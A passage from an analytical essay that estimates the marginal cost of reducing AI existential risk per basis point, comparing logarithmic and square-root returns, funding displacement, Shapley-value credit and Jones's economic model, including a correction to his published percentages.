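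A commenter replying to Lifland still guessed that returns are logarithmic from the start, with perhaps some increasing returns within the first $100 million or the first 100 people. This fits Todd's range well. If returns start to diminish at about $100 million, the next dollar achieves a tenth of the first billion's average once total spending reaches about $4 billion, and a hundredth at about $42 billion. Square-root returns diminish more slowly, reaching a tenth at $25 billion and a hundredth at $2.5 trillion, so the upper end of Todd's range more or less requires logarithmic returns. Another commenter had used logarithmic returns in published cost-effectiveness analyses of AI safety, but only for about the first $3 billion.

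Suppose that a field has spent $500 million so far and can buy the next basis point for $100 million, the lower end of Zhang's range. The table follows the price as spending grows. (Spending is far enough along the logarithmic curve that the price is simply proportional to the total.)

| Which dollar | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| The next one | $100 million | $100 million |
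| The next $1 billion, on average | $182 million | $137 million |
| The one after another $1 billion | $300 million | $173 million |
| The one after another $10 billion | $2.1 billion | $460 million |
| The one after another $100 billion | $20 billion | $1.4 billion |

The $20 billion in the last row matches Cotra's figure by coincidence, since hers was about pandemics. Two people could agree on this logarithmic curve and still publish prices 200 times apart, if one calculated the price of reducing risk with the next dollar and the other with the last dollar of a very large fortune.

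Few people are certain enough of the curve to use just one column. In another forum discussion, a commenter expected about $100 billion to be spent on existential risk over the next century whatever they did. They thought the next $10 billion might lower the risk by about 1 percentage point, or $100 million per basis point, and that each later $10 billion might achieve much less than a tenth of that. Someone objected that researchers understood the problem too poorly to be confident that the last dollar would achieve so little. If several curves are possible, the expected return is an average weighted by how likely each curve is, so the curves with higher returns raise it.

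A donor who gives each column of the table a 50% chance should average the basis points bought per dollar, not the prices. After another $100 billion, that gives a price of about $2.7 billion per basis point, much closer to one column's $1.4 billion than to the other's $20 billion. The same method works for the first billion, where the columns barely differ. Uncertainty about the curve is therefore a reason to expect a smaller drop in what a dollar buys, from the first dollar to the last, than a person's most pessimistic curve would suggest.

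### Where the margin is now

The $500 million in the table is a rough guess at total spending on AI safety through the end of 2024. It comes from filling in the years between the earlier yearly estimates (about $10 million at first, $50 million in 2020 and $100 million in 2024) and adding up all the years.

Counting people gives a rough check on the yearly figure. *A qualitative case for LTFF*, the Long-Term Future Fund's appeal for donations, estimates that $1 million pays for about ten person-years of work. At that rate, or $100,000 per person per year, the 1,100 full-time workers counted in 2025 would cost $110 million a year, and the roughly 2,000 people mentioned in 2026 would cost $200 million. These totals are probably too low, because AI companies pay their researchers much more than a small charitable fund pays independent ones, and large experiments need expensive computing.

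The answer also depends on whose spending we include. Philanthropic grants are the easiest to count. Government and company spending is harder, because government institutes study cyberattacks and biological weapons alongside the loss of control over AI, and a company may use the same staff and computers to make a model both safer and more useful. A donor still can't ignore this spending, because a problem that a company's safety team has solved is no longer there for a charity to solve. But a company that spends $100 million on stopping its chatbot from swearing has used up none of the opportunities a donor cares about.

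In a logarithmic estimate, tripling the figure for total spending triples the cost of the next basis point, provided the effect of a doubling stays the same. Suppose the field's latest doubling of spending removed 10 basis points of risk. If total spending is $500 million, the next basis point costs about $35 million. If the total is $1.5 billion, it costs about $104 million.

The estimates from 2021 are also out of date. By the same rough count, the field had spent a total of about $175 million by the end of 2020 and nearly three times that by the end of 2024. If returns are logarithmic, the marginal cost of reducing AI risk by a given amount should also have nearly tripled over those four years, before accounting for what people have learned about AI since the estimates were made.

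Some funders could add much faster to the spending that comes before the next dollar. The largest may be the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the AI company OpenAI. *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* suggests that it could spend billions of dollars a year by working like a venture studio, which develops an idea, recruits founders and helps them build an organisation. One such studio, Sutter Hill, invested $3.1 billion in 2021. The same analysis warns that there would be a shortage of talented people at every stage of this approach.

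The shortage would be severe if the money went to AI safety. At $100,000 per person-year, $3.1 billion would employ 31,000 people for a year, at least 15 times as many as the field has. A funder would have to pay higher salaries, buy computing power or fund people with much less experience, so each extra dollar could achieve much less, even in the first year.

Suppose spending on AI safety rose tenfold, from $100 million to $1 billion a year. Under logarithmic returns, the next basis point of risk reduction would cost ten times as much if the curve measures annual spending. But if knowledge accumulates, the relevant quantity is everything spent so far. Starting from $500 million, one year at the higher rate would bring the total to $1.5 billion and triple the cost of the next basis point. That cost would rise tenfold only after four and a half years. At the old rate, it would not quite have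 doubled in that time.

If the number of people working at once matters more, as in the model of 350 workers, the effect is immediate. In that model, one more worker in a field of 20,000 adds 0.87 microdooms, a tenth of what one more worker adds in a field of 2,000. The larger field still does more in total, removing about 17 percentage points of risk in the model instead of 13. So a big new commitment could greatly benefit the world while making everybody else's donations less cost-effective.

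The next dollar may become more valuable over time even as total spending grows. Cotra expected the best opportunities in AI safety to appear roughly five to ten years before transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly. Before then, funders know less about what the technology will look like and have fewer people to support. Later, so much money may have arrived that another dollar adds little. In 2021 she gave a median date of 2050 to 2060, so the best period would begin in the 2040s. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2032 would put that period at 2022 to 2027, and could reasonably think the next dollar is worth more today than it was in 2021, despite everything spent since.

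### When somebody else would have paid

All these prices assume that a donation adds to the total. Often it partly replaces money that another funder would have given, and its effect then depends on what that funder does instead. Let v be the risk reduction per dollar from the project the donor supports, m the reduction per dollar from the other funder's next-best use of the money, and d the share of the donation that the other funder would have covered. A dollar then achieves

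(1 − d) × v + d × m

If d is 100%, the donor has in effect given a dollar to the other funder, and the quality of the project doesn't matter. A large foundation that follows Cotra's rule already funds every project it finds that does more good per dollar than its last dollar, so a dollar it saves is worth the same as its last dollar. The table is for a project that costs $100 million per basis point and a foundation whose last dollar reduces risk at a cost of $1 billion per basis point.

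| Share the foundation would have paid | Donor's real cost per basis point |
|---|---|
| None | $100 million |
| 50% | $182 million |
| 90% | $526 million |
| All | $1 billion |

Displacement therefore means that a donor can choose a project by its next-dollar cost but actually pay the last-dollar cost. Todd's objection relies on displacement over time. If someone else would eventually fund the best work, donating to it now only frees their money for the last projects to be funded. In AI safety, though, later money can replace earlier money only if it arrives before the AI that the work is meant to make safe.

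Matched donations show the same effect less obviously. Open Philanthropy once offered the Long-Term Future Fund about $2 for every $1 it raised from the public. Zhang wrote on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, that he was reasonably confident the foundation wouldn't give this money without the public donations. So a donor could truthfully say that giving $1 brought the fund $3.

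But as Zhang pointed out, the $2 came from Open Philanthropy's own budget for longtermist work, so other longtermist projects lost it. Let the value of a dollar in the Long-Term Future Fund be 1 and its value in the foundation's other longtermist grants be m. The donor's dollar is then worth 3 − 2m. If the other grants are useless, it is worth $3. If they are half as good as the fund's, it is worth $2, and if they are equally good, it is worth the $1 the donor gave. If they are more than one and a half times as good, they lose more value than the fund gains, and the donor would do better to keep the dollar.

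The amount of displacement varies with the kind of grant. *A qualitative case for LTFF* argues that few others do the fund's work, such as supporting early-stage technical researchers outside the big companies, helping people move into the field, and keeping some funding independent of AI companies. The fund made this argument while asking for money, but Cotra gives it some support. She said that Open Philanthropy's grantmakers generally avoided assessing large numbers of early-career applicants individually, because each assessment took a lot of work for a small grant, and preferred to leave this to organisations like the one that runs the fund.

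On this account, the foundation was shorter of staff time and suitable applicants than of money. Cotra said in the interview that it was finding substantially fewer opportunities than it wanted. If such a foundation receives an extra $1 million, the money sits in the bank until it becomes part of its last-dollar spending. Someone with the time to find a good applicant whom the foundation would have missed can use the same sum to reduce risk at the next-dollar price.

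## When is the average the right figure to use?

A field's average cost-effectiveness is the right figure for someone choosing between all of its spending and none. Suppose a government is deciding whether to create the invented field, which removes 200 basis points of risk for $10 billion. If the government values a basis point at $100 million, the benefit is worth $20 billion. The next basis point would cost about $233 million, but this doesn't matter if nobody is proposing to spend more.

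The marginal cost matters if the government can choose the size of the programme. On the field's logarithmic curve, the next basis point costs $100 million once spending reaches about $4.2 billion. A programme of that size removes 163 basis points, and its benefits exceed its costs by $12.1 billion, while the full programme's benefits exceed its costs by $10 billion. The other $5.8 billion buys 37 basis points at about $157 million each, which is more than the government thinks they are worth, even though the full programme's average cost per basis point is below that value.

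Averages also suit judgements about the past. To decide whether NASA was right to spend $71 million on its asteroid survey, we compare the results of the whole survey with what would have happened without it. The poor returns on searching for the remaining asteroids don't count against the survey.

### From $1 billion to $10,000

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill estimate what $1 billion would do for AI safety. Since few readers could give that much, they also consider a hypothetical philanthropist, Shivani, who has $10,000, and credit her with a proportional share of the effect. If $1 billion lowers the risk from AI by 0.001 percentage points, her $10,000 lowers it by 1 in 10 billion. They call this reasoning "naive" but "approximately correct", and consider three ways to resist it.

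One objection is that small donors can't contribute to such work at all. The reply is that many of the organisations involved accept donations of any size and would expand in response.

Another is that returns increase with scale, so a small donation achieves less than its share. Greaves and MacAskill leave this open but think fairly strongly diminishing returns are much more likely, because projects differ in cost-effectiveness and a rational funder pays for the best ones first. They also cite studies that found diminishing returns in many other fields. Their theoretical argument assumes that funders can tell which projects are best, which is doubtful in a field without settled methods.

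If returns do diminish, Shivani's proportional share is too low. The $1 billion is money that nobody has spent yet, and her donation would be the first $10,000 of it. By the rough count in the previous section, AI safety had spent about $175 million in total by the end of 2020. On a logarithmic curve starting there, the first dollars of a new $1 billion achieve about three times the average for the whole $1 billion. (If somebody else is going to spend the $1 billion anyway, her donation comes on top of it and achieves less than half that average.)

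Diminishing returns have the opposite effect when the average includes past spending. The table compares three averages for the invented field with the cost of its next basis point, $233 million.

| Spending that the average covers | Average cost per basis point | Error from giving a small donor a proportional share |
|---|---|---|
| The $10 billion already spent | $50 million | Overstates the donor's effect 4.7 times |
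| The next $1 billion | $244 million | Understates it by about 5% |
| The next $10 billion | $335 million | Understates it by about 30% |

So the "naive" argument is safe, and even cautious, for a future programme, but the same division can be badly wrong when applied to a field's track record.

The third objection to the argument is that a chance of 1 in 10 billion is too small to act on. Greaves and MacAskill treat this as a general problem for expected value. But ignoring such small chances is an awkward rule for a group, because if 100,000 donors like Shivani each followed it, together they would turn down the whole $1 billion programme, even if some of them thought it was worth funding.

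### Minimum teams and single votes

When returns are increasing, the average can overstate or understate what one person adds. Suppose that a project lowers the risk by 100 microdooms if at least ten researchers work on it, and achieves nothing with fewer. A team of ten averages 10 microdooms per researcher. Someone who joins five others adds nothing, while someone who joins nine others adds all 100.

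A researcher may have to decide whether to join without knowing how many others will. If every number from zero to nine seems equally likely, the researcher has a one-in-ten chance of being the tenth member, so the expected effect is 10 microdooms, the same as the average. If the researcher is sure that either eight or nine others will join, and thinks the two equally likely, the expected effect is 50 microdooms, five times the average. If no more than five others could join, the expected effect is zero.

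A vote works the same way. *Utilitarianism and Voting* considers an election with 1,001 voters, in which your vote is decisive only if the other 1,000 split evenly. Suppose the better candidate would make each of the 1,001 people $100 better off, or $100,100 in total. The average is then $100 per voter, but the expected effect of your own vote depends on how likely you think the others are to split evenly.

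| Belief about the other 1,000 voters | Chance of a tie | Expected effect of your vote |
|---|---|---|
| Every score is equally likely | 1 in 1,001 | $100 |
| Each is equally likely to back either candidate | About 1 in 40 | About $2,500 |
| Each has a 60% chance of backing the favourite | About 1 in 29 billion | Less than a thousandth of a cent |

The last two rows unrealistically assume that people vote independently and that you know exactly how they lean. *Casting the Decisive Vote* argues that, unless the result is a foregone conclusion, the chance of being decisive can't be much lower than 1 in the number of voters. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated the chance from polls taken the week before the 2008 American presidential election. It was 1 in 60 million for the average voter and about 1 in 10 million in the states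 where a vote mattered most. Roughly 130 million people voted, so the average voter's chance was about twice 1 in the number of voters.

Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning extends beyond elections. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, Budolfson (2018) imagines a man who sells between 14,000 and 16,000 paper T-shirts every month. He always prints 20,000, and would print 25,000 the next month only if sales passed 18,000. One more buyer could in principle trigger 5,000 extra shirts. For the expected effect to be one extra shirt, the chance of this would have to be 1 in 5,000, and given the sales record it is far lower. A threshold therefore doesn't justify using the average unless the buyer has a reasonable chance of being near it. Budolfson thinks shoppers in real markets usually aren't near one, because of waste and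 slack in the supply chain.

Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, reply that ordinary shoppers know much less about total sales than the T-shirt buyer does. They use an economic estimate that if people bought a million more chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 more. Production might respond in large, irregular jumps, but a shopper who doesn't know how close the next jump is has to average over the possibilities. In one example, the shopper's uncertainty about annual American consumption has a standard deviation of 10 million chickens, and buying one more chicken causes farms to raise at least 0.68 more in expectation.

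Slack doesn't change this by itself. A shop that always orders 1,000 more chickens than it expects to sell wastes a lot of meat, but its orders still rise and fall with its sales. If messages between the shop and the farm often get lost, the effect of one purchase and the effect of a million shrink by the same proportion.

Both sides can accept the same mathematics, since they disagree mainly about what shoppers know. The reply to Budolfson has less evidence behind it when applied to AI safety. Isaacs and colleagues start from data on how production responds to large changes in demand, but nobody has measured how the risk from AI responds to a large increase in research.

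Uncertainty about a field's size justifies averaging over the sizes the newcomer considers possible, not over the field's whole history. Suppose a newcomer thinks the field has between 1,100 and 2,000 workers, with every number equally likely. On the logarithmic curve from the model of 350 workers, the expected effect of one more worker is about 11.5 microdooms. Averages that go back to the first worker are about six to ten times as high.

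### Newcomers who don't know how good they are

Newcomers are also usually uncertain about their own ability. The forum post on the value of an AI safety career was right that they should treat themselves as a random draw from the field and expect its mean talent, not its median. If one researcher in ten is worth 91 units and the other nine are worth 1 each, a random newcomer's expected worth is 10, although most will be worth 1.

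But a newcomer's effect depends on both how much good work they do and how much another piece of good work reduces the risk. The random-draw argument covers only the amount of work. The table applies this to the model of 350 workers, where the average worker adds 5.9 times as much as the next one would. It assumes that talent multiplies the amount of work a person does.

| Newcomer's talent | Without diminishing returns | With logarithmic returns |
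|---|---|---|
| Mean | 286 microdooms | 49 microdooms |
| Median | 31 microdooms | 5 microdooms |

A newcomer who follows the post's argument will correctly reject the median, 31, in favour of the mean, 286, but should then account for diminishing returns, which lowers the figure to 49. In this model, someone who wrongly uses the median and also forgets diminishing returns ends up closer to the right answer than someone who only forgets diminishing returns, because the two mistakes partly cancel.

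The random draw is only a starting point. A commenter under the post thought that people could make reasonable guesses about their place in the distribution from, say, their published research or the doctoral programmes that would admit them. People can also leave once they learn where they fall. If a tenth of the workers produce nine-tenths of the impact, a newcomer who plans to stay only if they prove to be in the top tenth keeps about nine-tenths of the expected impact and, nine times out of ten, is free to do something else.

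NunoSempere uses an average for a different reason, which is that one researcher's effect on the risk is too small to have intuitions about. NunoSempere instead guesses the effect of the whole AI safety community and values new entrants as a proportion of that effect. The estimate is meant to apply to funding talented researchers through schemes such as MATS, which mentors people entering the field. NunoSempere thinks MATS is probably at least as cost-effective as the community's average, because it selects participants carefully.

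Selecting more productive recruits could make up for diminishing returns, but they may have to be much more productive than average. In a field of 1,100 people with logarithmic returns from the first worker, a recruit would need to be seven times as productive as the average member to match the field's average effect per person. With square-root returns, twice as productive would be enough.

### Sharing the credit

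People also use averages to divide the credit for a joint result. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, extends this to contributors who aren't alike. Each contributor's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every order in which the contributors could have joined. The shares add up to the total, and equal contributors get equal shares, so in a team of identical workers each worker's share is the average.

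*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives an example with two donors, Alice and Bob, who have $1,000 each. Project P needs $2,000 and does 15 units of good. Projects Q and R need $1,000 each and do 10 units each. If both donors give to P, each can truthfully claim to have made a difference of 15, since P would have failed without either of them, but the two claims add up to 30. Alice's Shapley value is the average of what she adds if she gives before Bob, which is nothing, and what she adds if she gives after him, which is 15. Her value is therefore 7.5, and so is Bob's. If they fund Q and R instead, each has a Shapley value of 10.

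Sempere argues that donors who maximise the difference they make individually will choose P and produce 15 units, while donors who maximise their Shapley values will choose Q and R and produce 20. His first claim is too strong. If Bob is giving to P, Alice does more good by completing it, but if Bob is giving to R, her $1,000 would be useless to P and she should choose Q. Donors who consider only their own difference can therefore get stuck at P, but they won't necessarily end up there. If they can talk beforehand, they can decide together how to spend their $2,000, and they can see that 20 units is more than 15 without calculating anybody's share.

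Shares become misleading when Bob has already paid for half of P and can't get his money back. A commenter pointed out that Alice would still get 10 from Q and only 7.5 from P on a simple calculation, so she would choose Q and the world would lose 5 units. Another commenter replied that a correct calculation treats Bob's payment as fixed, which raises Alice's value for P to 15. That is true, but it turns the Shapley value back into the ordinary comparison between what happens with her gift and what happens without it. (Large funders deal with each other repeatedly, so Alice's choice this year may change what Bob does next year. In that case she should count the change among the effects of her gift.)

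The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar objection decades earlier in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984), where he rejected the view that each person's effect is a share of the total. In an example that Carter retells in *Dilemmas*, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform that raises a lift. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people by yourself while a fifth volunteer takes your place. A quarter of a hundred is 25, so someone who compares shares joins the platform, and ten people die who could have been saved. Dividing the credit equally among all five volunteers gives 20 each, which is still more than ten, so that person would still choose the platform.

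The same thing happens in the model of 350 workers if the workers are identical. Each has a Shapley value of about 291 microdooms. A newcomer gets an equal share of about 290, but the field's total rises by only 50. The remaining 240 come out of the other workers' shares, which fall by about 0.7 each. A prize committee could reasonably credit the newcomer with 290, but someone deciding whether to join should use 50.

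Shapley values are more useful for checking whether several organisations have claimed the same result. Sempere supposes that saving a life takes four parties, all of them necessary, and that each spends $5,000. Each can say it saved a life for $5,000, but saving that life cost $20,000 in total, and Shapley values give the same $20,000 figure. A funder considering paying for all four needs that figure. A donor who can supply the last $5,000 when the other three have already paid should use the $5,000 figure.

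Calculating Shapley values for existential risk would require knowing what every possible combination of contributors would have achieved. Sempere later called this "even more impossible" than a randomised trial, and suggested lowering estimates roughly in proportion to the number of people or steps needed. That discount prevents double counting when someone adds up many groups' achievements. But a researcher about to become the tenth member of a team that needs ten shouldn't divide the result by ten.

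## Is a figure for what society should pay a figure for what a dollar buys?

The government paid for the invented field because it valued a basis point at $100 million, which was just an assumption. Economists have a standard way to estimate this willingness to pay, but the price of a basis point may be far lower or higher. Several well-known claims that the world spends too little on AI safety rest mainly on the value, either with an assumed price or without one.

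### What a basis point is worth

American agencies use the value of a statistical life to put a price on safety. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that researchers estimate this value by finding out what people will pay for a small cut in their own risk of dying, often 1 in 10,000. They either ask people or look at what people pay for smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

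A risk of 1 in 10,000 is one basis point. At $10 million a life, taking one basis point off the risk of extinction is worth $1,000 to each American, or $340 billion to all 340 million of them. Jones's figure of $100,000 per person for avoiding a 1% risk is that $1,000 multiplied by 100. Scaling up that far is already questionable, because $100,000 is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000), and someone who would pay $1,000 for the first basis point can't keep paying at that rate for a hundred of them.

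Governments don't behave as if they accepted this value. In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) guesses that about $3 billion of American spending has halved the risk of a devastating asteroid impact, which saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation over ten years. That comes to around $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the benchmark she takes from Jones. At $0.75 million per life, a basis point is worth only about $26 billion to Americans.

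The asteroid figure assumes constant returns. It also may only show that governments spend too little on asteroids too. Chevalier suggests that voters struggle to judge very small probabilities, and that each country has a reason to let others pay, since stopping an asteroid or a rogue AI protects everybody. She also allows that people may really care less about extinction than the sum of their individual deaths would imply.

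### Jones's model

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much of its income a society should give up. People have income y and spend x of it on reducing the risk, which leaves y − x to consume. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If people survive, the rest of their lives is worth V, and a factor β discounts it because it lies in the future. They choose x to maximise

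u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

where u is the satisfaction they get from consuming. The best x satisfies

u′(y − x) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is what people lose by consuming one dollar less. The right side is what they gain by spending that dollar on reducing the risk, which is the fall in the risk multiplied by the value of surviving. At the best x, the loss and the gain from the last dollar are equal.

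To get a number out of this, Jones has to choose a formula for δ(x). If z is total spending measured in years of GDP, his formula amounts to

δ = δ₀ × [1 − φ × (1 − (1 − ξ)^z)]

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that unlimited spending could remove, and ξ is the share of the removable part that spending one year's GDP would remove. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, and φ and ξ are both 0.5. Spending a year's GDP then lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%, and no amount of money gets it below 0.5%.

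Both φ and ξ are shares of the risk, so the cut is relative. The same year's GDP would take 50 basis points off a 2% risk. If the risk is higher than Jones's 1%, the same money therefore buys a larger absolute reduction.

Jones doesn't estimate φ or ξ. In the August 2025 slides, which share the paper's title, Jones works out the $100,000 and then adds, "Incomplete so far: how effective is mitigation?" The model assumes an answer to that question, and its result depends heavily on the assumption.

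| Assumption changed from the baseline | Best spending, as published (share of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| ξ is 0.8 instead of 0.5 | 12.5% |
| ξ is 0.2 | 7.2% |
| ξ is 0.1 | Nothing |
| φ is 0.2 instead of 0.5 | 5.9% |
| φ is 0.1 | Nothing |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 0.1% | Nothing |

When ξ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the best amount to spend falls, because removing most of the removable risk takes less money. So in these cases, a larger recommended budget doesn't mean that a dollar achieves more.

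Jones then drew the unknowns at random 10 million times, with the risk ranging from 0% to 2%, φ from 0 to 1 and ξ from 0 to 0.99. The best share to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the draws and zero in 33.1%, so in this model mitigation is nearly always worth either a huge sum or nothing. The 65.1% is a share of draws from ranges that Jones picked, not the probability that large spending is justified. Averaged over those ranges, spending a year's GDP removes about half of the removable risk.

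### A problem with the published percentages

The 15.8% figure is too high for the inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $33,000 per person. Even removing the whole 1% risk would be worth only $100,000.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model treats ten years as a single period and sets the period's income equal to 1, so spending 0.158 means spending 1.58 years of GDP. But it enters the value of a life as roughly 122, which is measured in years of consumption (180, less an allowance for ageing and discounting). Measured in ten-year periods, the value should be about 12. Putting 122 into the condition for the last dollar reproduces the published figures. With 12, even the first dollar returns only 42 cents of benefit, and the best amount to spend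 in the baseline is zero.

The same thing happens in all the other cases in his table of results that count only people alive today. One further case gives weight to a future population as large as the present one, and there the best share falls from 29.5% of GDP to under 3%. A rough recalculation of the simulations gives zero in more than four-fifths of the draws, instead of a third. (The August slides repeat the March figures, and the average and the share of zeros in Gilson's 2026 article match them too.)

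Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, avoids the problem in his version of the calculation, which appears in his conference slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* He calculates the best spending per person as $100,000 multiplied by an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones had suggested that an elasticity of at least 0.01 was plausible, and Lashkari put two question marks over that number. At 0.01, the best spending is $1,000 per person, or 1.8% of one year's consumption. Jones also gets 1.8% from the same inputs, but in his model people pay it every year for the whole period.

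The argument for spending a lot still works after the units are corrected, but it requires a higher risk. With ten-year periods the error is a factor of ten, so the published percentages are right for risks ten times as high. The best share of GDP to spend is 8.3% if the risk is 5%, and 15.8% if it is 10%. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so someone who takes those answers at face value can still accept the paper's main conclusion. But the researchers weren't asked for the chance that everyone dies within ten years. The paper's most striking claim, that a 1% risk is enough to justify spending a lot, doesn't hold on Jones's assumptions about effectiveness.

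Those assumptions also imply a price for reducing risk. In the baseline, spending a year of American GDP, about $30 trillion, reduces risk by 25 basis points. That is an average of $1.2 trillion per basis point, compared with a value of $340 billion. The price depends on the assumed values of φ and ξ and is not a finding, so anyone who quotes it as Jones's estimate of the cost of AI safety has misread the paper.

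It is also hard to say what the money would be for. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how AI develops. If the best precaution is to build AI more slowly, the cost is mostly lost growth, which wouldn't appear in a safety budget.

### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley start from a package of measures for the American government to fund: vaccines and protective equipment, a network for detecting new pathogens in wastewater, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe (one that kills at least 5 billion people) by at least 0.1 percentage points.

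The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is absolute. They put the combined risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI at about 1.85% a decade, so the relative reduction is about 5%. Their best guess is 0.5 points, or 27% of the risk. To support the lower figure, they ask the reader to imagine many worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and to consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They find that plausible, but it is still a judgement about effectiveness, as φ and ξ are.

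They make the rest of the calculation deliberately harsh. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion out of 9 billion people kills each American with probability 5/9, so 0.1 points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later, and they discount at 7% a year:

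$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

The package passes, because $646 billion is more than $400 billion. With a reduction of 0.5 points, the department's main value of $11.8 million, and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

This test compares the whole package with no package. Suppose that the first $300 billion removed 9 basis points of risk and the last $100 billion removed one. On Shulman and Thornley's harsh assumptions, a basis point is worth $64.6 billion, so the whole package would still pass even though its last $100 billion lost about $35 billion. They note that the best items must have better benefit-cost ratios than the package, and by the same arithmetic the worst items have worse ones. They recommend funding every measure that passes a cost-benefit test, which would require testing the items one at a time.

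That matters for AI because AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion, about 3% of the itemised total of $320 billion, while biological defences get more than nine-tenths. The package would pass even if the AI research achieved nothing.

Tested by itself, the AI item has a low threshold to meet. To be worth $10 billion, it has to lower the risk by 0.15 basis points, or about 15 microdooms. Ord's 10% for the century comes to roughly 1% a decade, so the research would need to remove about 1/700 of the decade's AI risk. Greaves and MacAskill's 1% for $1 billion would exceed that many times over. This doesn't show whether an eleventh billion would be worth spending, let alone a hundredth.

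### "Underfunded by more than 3 OOMs"

An October 2025 forum post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, used Jones's paper to estimate the funding gap. It summarises his conclusion as spending of 1% to 8% of American GDP a year, or $290 billion to $1.5 trillion. It divides this by the roughly $100 million the world spent on AI safety in 2024, and concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times more.

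The upper end contains a slip, since 8% of GDP is about $2.3 trillion. Jones's 8% is the average over his simulations, and about two-thirds of them reach 1%, so "1% to 8%" isn't a range he gives.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) make a similar inference in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that a benevolent planner would pay a great deal to avoid the risk of an AI takeover that ends in catastrophe, even when the risk is low, and infer an "alarming underinvestment" in safety. But a high willingness to pay shows that spending is too low only if the next dollar would reduce the risk by enough to justify spending it.

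One reader of the post, who had not read Jones's paper, asked how much risk reduction Jones assumed a dollar would buy. Jones does make an assumption about this, but the post leaves it out. The same reader worried that suddenly spending $100 billion a year could make things worse, since many people in the field already accuse each other of raising the risk. If an additional dollar does harm, spending it isn't justified, however high the value of a statistical life.

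Another commenter objected that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, while Jones's calculation uses $10 million, 2,000 times as much. The objection is sound, but the $10 million is the most an American agency would pay to save an American, not what AI safety costs per life. A programme that only just passed the American test, at $340 billion per basis point, would also protect everyone else. Each basis point would save 800,000 present lives in expectation, at $425,000 each, which is 85 times what the charities spend per life.

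AI safety is as cost-effective as a charity that saves a life for $5,000 when reducing risk by a basis point costs $4 billion, so the two standards give different results over a wide range of prices.

| Cost of a basis point | American government's test, at $10 million a life | Compared with a $5,000 charity, counting present lives everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Below $4 billion | Passes | AI safety saves more lives per dollar |
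| $4 billion to $340 billion | Passes | The charity saves more |
| Above $340 billion | Fails | The charity saves more |

Shulman and Thornley's package falls in the middle band. If its $400 billion reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it saves a life for about $80,000. On their best guess, it saves one for about $16,000. Either figure would be excellent for a government that spends millions per life on road safety, but poor for a donor who cares only about people alive today and could give to the charity instead.

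The post's author agreed with the comment, and replied that Jones wasn't ranking causes for donors. On this reading, Jones was addressing policymakers in the terms they already use, counting only American lives over the next 20 years or so. That is a fair defence of Jones, because a government that declines to spend $100 billion on AI safety is unlikely to spend the money on bed nets instead. It is a weaker defence of the claim in the post's title, because donors also read "underfunded" as advice about where to give.

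### How much of the claim survives

The direction of the claim is easier to defend than its size. On the standard valuation, the United States should buy the next basis point if it costs less than $340 billion, and every marginal price discussed so far for AI is far below that. Jones's $1.2 trillion is higher, but his formula is nearly linear at first, so the first million dollars has almost the same effect per dollar as the first trillion. This leaves out the possibility that a tiny field still has cheap and useful things to do.

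How far spending should rise depends on the shape of the returns curve. Suppose returns are logarithmic and the field has spent $500 million so far, the figure from the earlier rough count. The price of a basis point then rises in proportion to total spending, and the government should stop spending when that price reaches $340 billion.

| Price of the next basis point today | Total spending when the price reaches $340 billion | Yearly spending, if spread over ten years |
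|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1.7 trillion | $170 billion |
| $1 billion | $170 billion | $17 billion |
| $10 billion | $17 billion | $1.7 billion |

The first row is 1,700 times what the world spent in 2024, which is more than three orders of magnitude, as the post claims. The last row is 17 times that spending. On this curve, the title is true only if the next basis point costs less than about $170 million today. Jones's paper contains no evidence about that price.

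The August slides call $100 billion a year "straightforward to justify", which is 1,000 times the 2024 figure. Under the paper's baseline assumptions, $100 billion buys about 0.12 basis points of risk reduction, worth $39 billion to Americans. To justify spending that much, someone has to believe that the risk is higher than 1% or that spending is more effective than Jones assumed. Many people in the field believe both, but they would be relying on their own estimates of what a dollar buys.

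## How much of the disagreement disappears in a common unit?

Published estimates of what a dollar buys are given as lives saved, microdooms per career, and various percentages. Dollars per basis point of absolute risk reduction can serve as a common unit for all of them. The conversions and comparisons below are new calculations from the published inputs, so the original writers may not accept them.

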